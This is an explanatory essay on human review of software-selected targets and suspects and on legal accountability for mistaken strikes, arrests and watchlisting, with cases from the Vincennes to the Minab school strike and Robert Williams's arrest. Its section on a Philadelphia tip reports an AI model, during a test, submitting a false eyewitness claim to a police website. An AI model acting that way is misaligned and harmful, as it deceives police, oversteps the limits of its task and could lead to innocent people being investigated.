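If a proper check took two hours, checking 37,000 names would take 74,000 hours, which is a year's work for 37 officers or about five weeks' work for 370. An army could find that many people if it considered the checks important enough. If it could not spare them, it would have to shorten the list.

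### Two people instead of one

The clearest rule requiring a second opinion is Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

EU and national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate, and these are the agencies most likely to arrest or deport someone because of a match. The rule also covers only biometric matches, so it would not apply to a program that ranks people by their phone records. According to the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically, so two officers who each clicked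 "confirm" without checking the match might formally satisfy the rule.

A second check helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, one reviewer accepted about 21% of the false matches at the strict setting. If two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would accept about 4%. But most reviewers will mistake two strangers who look almost identical for the same person, so the real figure would be between 4% and 21%.

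Requiring two people to confirm each match will also lead them to reject more correct matches. The same reviewers recognised only 67% of the difficult pairs that did show one person, so two reviewers judging independently would both confirm about 45% of them. Trained examiners should do much better, and when reviewers disagree, police can often look for other evidence instead of dropping the case.

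Research on combining judgements also supports keeping the two checks independent. Hua and colleagues cite earlier studies in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgements gave better results than either alone. An officer who sees a colleague's approval before deciding is not judging independently.

### Judging first, planted errors and daily limits

Another remedy is to make officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that displays which lead with a recommendation made people more inclined to say yes, even when their overall performance did not change. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding the recommendation until people have recorded their own judgement reduces automation bias more reliably than explaining the recommendation does. However, three measures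 of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

In both the drone and the face-matching experiments, many participants who had already committed to an answer changed it when the machine's answer differed. Recording an officer's first judgement is therefore not enough if the officer can overwrite it. A stronger safeguard would keep the first answer and send every case where the two answers differ to somebody else.

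This is harder with a list of suspects, because even without seeing the scores, the officer knows that the machine picked everyone on it. The agency would have to mix in people the machine had not picked, which leads to a third remedy, planting false cases.

The argument for planting errors is that people get worse at finding them when they are rare. In an earlier experiment described by Mueller and colleagues, participants missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly half of them when only a tenth of the pairs were. Kokje and colleagues found no such effect, but their rare-mismatch conditions contained only two or four mismatched pairs, so their result is weak evidence against the effect.

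Planted cases also show how often reviewers miss errors. If a supervisor adds 20 false names to an officer's list of 400 and the officer approves 15 of them, the officer is probably missing about three-quarters of errors of that kind. The false names have to resemble the system's real mistakes, such as a son carrying his father's phone, because anyone can reject an obvious fake. The agency also needs a reliable way to remove them before anybody acts on the list. The evidence for this remedy is indirect because it comes from volunteers matching faces, but an agency could easily test it on its own staff.

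Daily limits on the number of names would stop a machine from producing them faster than people can check them, but extra time does little on its own. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who saw the faces for ten seconds instead of two were only about two percentage points more accurate, because they were still looking at the same photographs. A limit helps if officers use the time to obtain evidence that the machine did not have.

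Making that evidence easy to reach also helps. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An officer is more likely to read an intercepted message if it is one click away than if they have to request it from another unit.

A limit would change the size of the operation as well as the quality of the checks. At two hours a name, ten officers would need 925 working days to review 37,000 names. The commander would have to decide which people mattered enough to investigate, as the Israeli army reportedly did in earlier wars.

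### When people reject correct warnings

The main argument against adding more human checks is that people make mistakes too, including rejecting a machine's correct answer. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement.

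*Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) takes this argument furthest, suggesting that human control may become unnecessary for compliance with humanitarian law, or even hinder it. The face-matching experiments give this some support. People helped by a machine were less accurate than the machine alone. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, no participant did as well as a system that got every pair right, even though the researchers had told participants that it was more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

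Two figures that look even worse for human judgement are probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but they counted anyone who did not change their answer as rejecting the advice. Their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are close to the number of easier rounds in which participants should have received AI advice of any kind, so the totals seem to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. If so, people rejected correct warnings less often than reported, although the published totals do not show by how much.

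The better results for machines also come from matching good photographs of faces, which software now does better than most people. They are not evidence that software is better than a careful analyst at identifying whether a man belongs to an armed group.

Accuracy scores also penalize a volunteer equally for rejecting a true match and accepting a false one. But for an agency, a wrong rejection usually means more investigation or a missed arrest, while a wrong approval can imprison or kill an innocent person.

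An agency could therefore let either the person or the machine block an action. Under that rule, a cautious officer could keep a name off the list whatever its score, and the warning on the Vincennes would have prevented the attack. The rule would be hard to follow on a ship whose crew believe an aircraft is about to attack them, because they could die if they waited. It would be much easier to follow with a list of names, because there is usually time to investigate a disagreement.

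## Who answers when the wrong person is selected?

A government is usually responsible for a mistaken attack or arrest by its own forces, whether or not software picked the person. Holding individuals responsible is much harder. Punishing a commander for a wartime mistake generally requires proof of intent, or at least proof that the commander knowingly took a risk, and the victim's family rarely has a court to go to. Someone wrongly arrested in peacetime can often sue without proving that anyone meant harm, provided they find out why the police chose them.

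### The state

A state is responsible for breaches of international law by its organs, including its army and police, even when they exceed their orders. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001, and *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) notes that lawyers widely regard them as customary law. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a warring party is also responsible for everything its armed forces do and must, where appropriate, pay compensation for violations. A government can't escape responsibility by blaming a program its officers used, and the claimant usually doesn't have to show who set the program's cut-off score for selecting targets.

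West relies on state responsibility for cases in which no individual is criminally liable. This safeguard is limited because a state is responsible only if it has breached an international obligation. A state whose planners made every feasible check may owe nothing for killing the wrong person. Any claim also normally belongs to the victim's state rather than the family, and often no court has jurisdiction over it.

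After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996. Without admitting legal liability, the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for everyone else. Relatives also sued in American courts, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court threw out their claims against both the government and the companies that had built the ship's combat system.

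### Commanders and the officers who approve names

The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. In general, the accused must mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. If an officer ordered a strike on the landlord because he honestly believed she was a fighter, he did not intend to attack a civilian, however careless he was.

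Courts differ on whether recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crimes conviction. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. ICC judges have read their own statute more narrowly, requiring the accused to have been nearly certain of the result.

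This difference matters for lists with a known error rate. Suppose an officer approves attacks on 100 people from a list he knows to be 90% accurate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 names are right is about one in 38,000, so he can be practically certain that at least one of the people is not a militant. But he also thinks each person is 90% likely to be one. A prosecutor normally has to prove a crime against particular victims, and the officer never knew that any particular person was a civilian, so recklessness describes his conduct much better than intent does.

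Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates were committing war crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A general who never saw the targets' names can be liable, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. A program can't commit a crime, and an officer who made an honest mistake hasn't committed one.

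West therefore puts more weight on the commander's decision to use the system. Before relying on it, she argues, a commander needs to know how many people in the area are of doubtful status, how well the system distinguishes fighters from civilians, how often its data are updated and how strongly it favours holding fire. In her view, using a system that does worse than the commander's own staff would in the same situation violates humanitarian law even if no civilian dies. Whoever let Israeli officers adopt Lavender's lists unexamined would have had trouble meeting this demanding standard. But not every violation of humanitarian law is a war crime, so a violation need not lead to a prosecution.

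Armies seldom punish anyone for selecting the wrong person, even when people make every decision. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, including seven children. The military had followed his car for about eight hours, believing he worked for Islamic State. An Air Force inspector general found errors and confirmation bias but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

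### The responsibility gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a weapon that chooses its own targets. He reasoned that the programmer could not predict the choice, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch argues on legal grounds that a court would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator can't understand, and that victims would face obstacles in suing the machine's developers. The group concludes that autonomous weapons would undermine the right to a remedy, which requires states to prosecute serious violations and provide reparations.

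The usual reply to concern about a responsibility gap is that someone always chose to deploy the system. West calls the concern "overblown" and thinks critics wrongly assume that every civilian death in war could lead to a criminal conviction. She compares AI with existing weapons, which also involve many people. In her view, a commander who deploys an AI system knowing that its use will probably result in a war crime is as guilty as one who knowingly does the same with artillery. If the commander took appropriate care, an investigation may still find a programmer or operator at fault. West does not regard the remaining cases, unforeseeable failures of hardware or software, as crimes because no human was at fault.

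The Kabul strike supports her comparison, since humans controlled it and nobody was convicted. But she accepts that unforeseeable software failures are more likely with AI. If armies use more systems that fail in ways nobody expected, there will be more deaths for which nobody answers, even though the law has stayed the same.

It is much harder to call a failure unforeseeable when a list has a known 10% error rate. Blame is still hard to assign, because many people contributed to each mistake. One person chose the training data, another lowered the cut-off, a third let officers skip the raw intelligence, and a fourth approved the name in 20 seconds. The fourth is the easiest to identify but had the least power to prevent the mistake. If anyone is blamed for a predictable share of wrong names, it should mainly be the people who set the cut-off and decided how little checking was enough.

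### Developers and suppliers

A developer who knowingly builds a program to help an army attack civilians could be an accomplice to a war crime. Carelessness with training data is not a war crime, and a civil suit over it would be difficult in the United States. Besides the *Koohi* ruling, a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors whose equipment met reasonably precise government specifications, as long as they warned the government of dangers they knew about. Suppliers therefore have a good reason to disclose their error rates.

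Civilian suppliers have less protection. The American credit bureau TransUnion flagged people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their first and last names matched a government sanctions list. A class of 8,185 people sued. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only 1,853 of them could claim damages over these alerts, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to outside businesses. By this reasoning, a wrong entry in a company's files may not count as a legal harm until the company passes it on.

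A new EU directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for lost liberty or privacy in themselves, which are the main things a person loses through a mistaken arrest or wiretap. Suppliers' conditions of use don't provide compensation for these losses either, because they are promises between the supplier and its customer.

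### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Although the attackers had selected a place rather than a named person, the case is the best recent wartime test of who answers when software helps to choose a target.

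AI's role in the school strike remains unsettled. Bloomberg reported that Palantir's Maven system had recommended the site. Officials who described an internal Pentagon review to Bloomberg said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan (2026) summarises the review in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline goes too far, since AI was only one of the causes the officials gave and the Pentagon has not published the review. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

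If the reports are right, old information contributed at least as much to the mistake as the software did. An analyst working by hand from the same images might have made it too. But people had to approve the target, and the duty to verify it would have included checking how old the images were.

The United States opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on 13 July in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had still not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

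The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its findings in September. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission thought US forces had targeted the school building intentionally, and rejected the idea that they hit it by accident while attacking the military facility next door. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, more cautiously calls the war crimes possible. That caution is right, because reasonable grounds fall well short of the proof a criminal court needs.

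The mission found that the strike on the building was intentional but named the crime as an indiscriminate attack. These findings are compatible because soldiers can deliberately aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. If that happened at Minab, any individual's guilt would depend on what they knew about the risk, which outsiders can't judge without the Pentagon's records. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) argues that the United States apparently failed to take all feasible precautions and should investigate the attack as a war crime.

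The United States is the party most clearly responsible for any breach, whatever Maven recommended. But Iran has no obvious court in which to bring a claim. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the United States has ended the 1955 treaty that Iran used to bring earlier cases at the International Court of Justice.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

The first publicly known wrongful arrest based on facial recognition in the United States began in October 2018, when a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The following March, an examiner with the Michigan State Police compared a poor-quality still from the shop's video with a database of 49 million photographs. An expired driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, ranked ninth among the candidates the software returned, according to the ACLU, which later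 represented him. The examiner warned in the report that the result was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

Detroit police put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She was judging the same resemblance that had led the software to Williams, so her choice was not independent evidence. A detective used her identification to obtain an arrest warrant.

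On 9 January 2020, officers handcuffed Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, then held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he put the still beside his face to show that he was not the man in it, and a detective said the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective in April 2021, but not the companies that supplied the software. In June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before showing a witness a suspect's photo, they need independent, reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used it to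 obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The line-up rule is the most useful part, because it stops police from counting the same resemblance twice. But the settlement binds only Detroit.

### Lawsuits, evidence and the right to be told

Other people may find it harder to win a lawsuit. Americans can sue local police for violating their constitutional rights, but qualified immunity protects an officer unless earlier law had clearly established that the conduct was unlawful. A city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation.

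People harmed by federal officers such as ICE agents usually sue the United States itself. In 2017, FBI agents broke into the wrong house in Atlanta and held a family at gunpoint. The team leader blamed his satnav, which he threw away before the family's lawyers could ask for it. The Supreme Court revived the family's suit in 2025 but left open whether an exception for officials' discretionary decisions protects the government. If ICE breaks down a family's door because ELITE supplied an old address, that family could face the same dispute.

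Courts can also exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man because a neighbouring county's computer wrongly listed a warrant for him, then found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the error was isolated and merely negligent. It suggested that reckless or systemic errors might justify exclusion, so a defendant seeking it would need to know how often the database was wrong. Excluding evidence doesn't help someone like Williams, whose case never reached trial.

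In Britain and the EU, people can ask the police for the data held about them, have mistakes corrected and claim compensation, including for distress, if their data was processed unlawfully. Police may withhold data to protect an investigation. These rights can help someone the police never arrested, but they work best against factual errors. The landlord's call records are accurate, so she would have to persuade a regulator or court that the inference from them was unlawful or wrong.

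When police explain an arrest, they may not mention that they used software. Williams found out from the detective's remark. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant, Francisco Arteaga, details of the facial recognition system that had identified him, including its error rates. Defence lawyers can ask for such details only if they know that police used a system.

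### Secret watchlists and spyware

In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and accidentally put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the American No Fly List. Police detained her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She sued the following year, and the government defended the case until a judge ruled in 2014 that it had to correct its records. No AI was involved, but the case illustrates how secrecy can keep even a simple error from being corrected when nobody wants to defend it on its merits.

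The US Department of Homeland Security runs a redress programme for travellers. Since 2015, US citizens and permanent residents who were denied boarding because of the no-fly list have been able to learn whether they are on it, and sometimes receive a summary of the reasons. Foreigners, and people on the broader watchlists that only trigger extra searches, generally aren't told whether they are listed. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal examines complaints about surveillance in secret, but someone whose complaint fails may not learn whether they were lawfully watched or not watched at all.

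Spyware targets often learn of the hack from Apple or WhatsApp rather than from a government. In some countries, they can sue the foreign state responsible. Britain's High Court ruled in 2022 that Saudi Arabia had no immunity from a claim by Ghanem Al-Masarir, a dissident in London whose phones had been infected with Pegasus spyware. The court awarded him more than £3 million in January 2026. But in 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's suit against Ethiopia over spyware on his home computer, because part of the wrongdoing had taken place abroad.

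### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was running a test in which it had asked the model to make up tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. No person had selected the case or written the tip.

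ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip, which named nobody. In it, the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street given on the page. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide detectives. The tip therefore selected no one, but a detective who believed it might have started looking for a person who fitted the description.

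Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and judges that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

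Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give police information about an offence when you know you have none. It would be hard to convict anyone here, because no person knew about the tip when the model sent it. But Anthropic should clearly answer for it, because it chose to run the test on live websites, and its instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but not filling in forms. If the tip had named a neighbour and led to his arrest, he could have argued that the company was negligent, and that the police were too if they arrested him on an anonymous tip alone.

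### War and policing compared

| | Armed conflict | Policing and surveillance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to investigate | States must investigate suspected war crimes, which can leave out honest mistakes | States must investigate killings by police, but a wrongful arrest or search usually needs a complaint |
| Records | Humanitarian law has no specific rule on logging how software selected a target | EU law will require logs for high-risk systems from December 2027, while US rules vary |
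| Notice | Families may never receive an official explanation | Police must give reasons for an arrest, but secret surveillance may stay secret |
| Compensation | Usually a matter between governments, or a voluntary payment | Individuals can sue, though immunities defeat many claims |

Policing does better on all four points, but its advantage is smallest where surveillance is secret. In both settings, records matter most, because without them investigators can't reconstruct the decision and victims can't prove their claims. According to West, 54 states had by 2024 endorsed a US-led declaration under which their own defence staff should be able to audit military AI. The declaration is not binding and gives outsiders no access.

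The EU's rules are more specific. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record which database the system searched, which image produced the match and who verified it. Agencies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short, since Detroit police arrested Williams ten months after the search that picked him out.

The cases also differ in who could demand compensation. Williams could sue Detroit himself, while the families of the airliner's passengers depended on Iran to negotiate for them. Williams received $300,000 for a wrongful arrest and about 30 hours in custody. The United States paid the same sum for each wage earner killed on the airliner, but in 1996, when the money was worth about twice as much.
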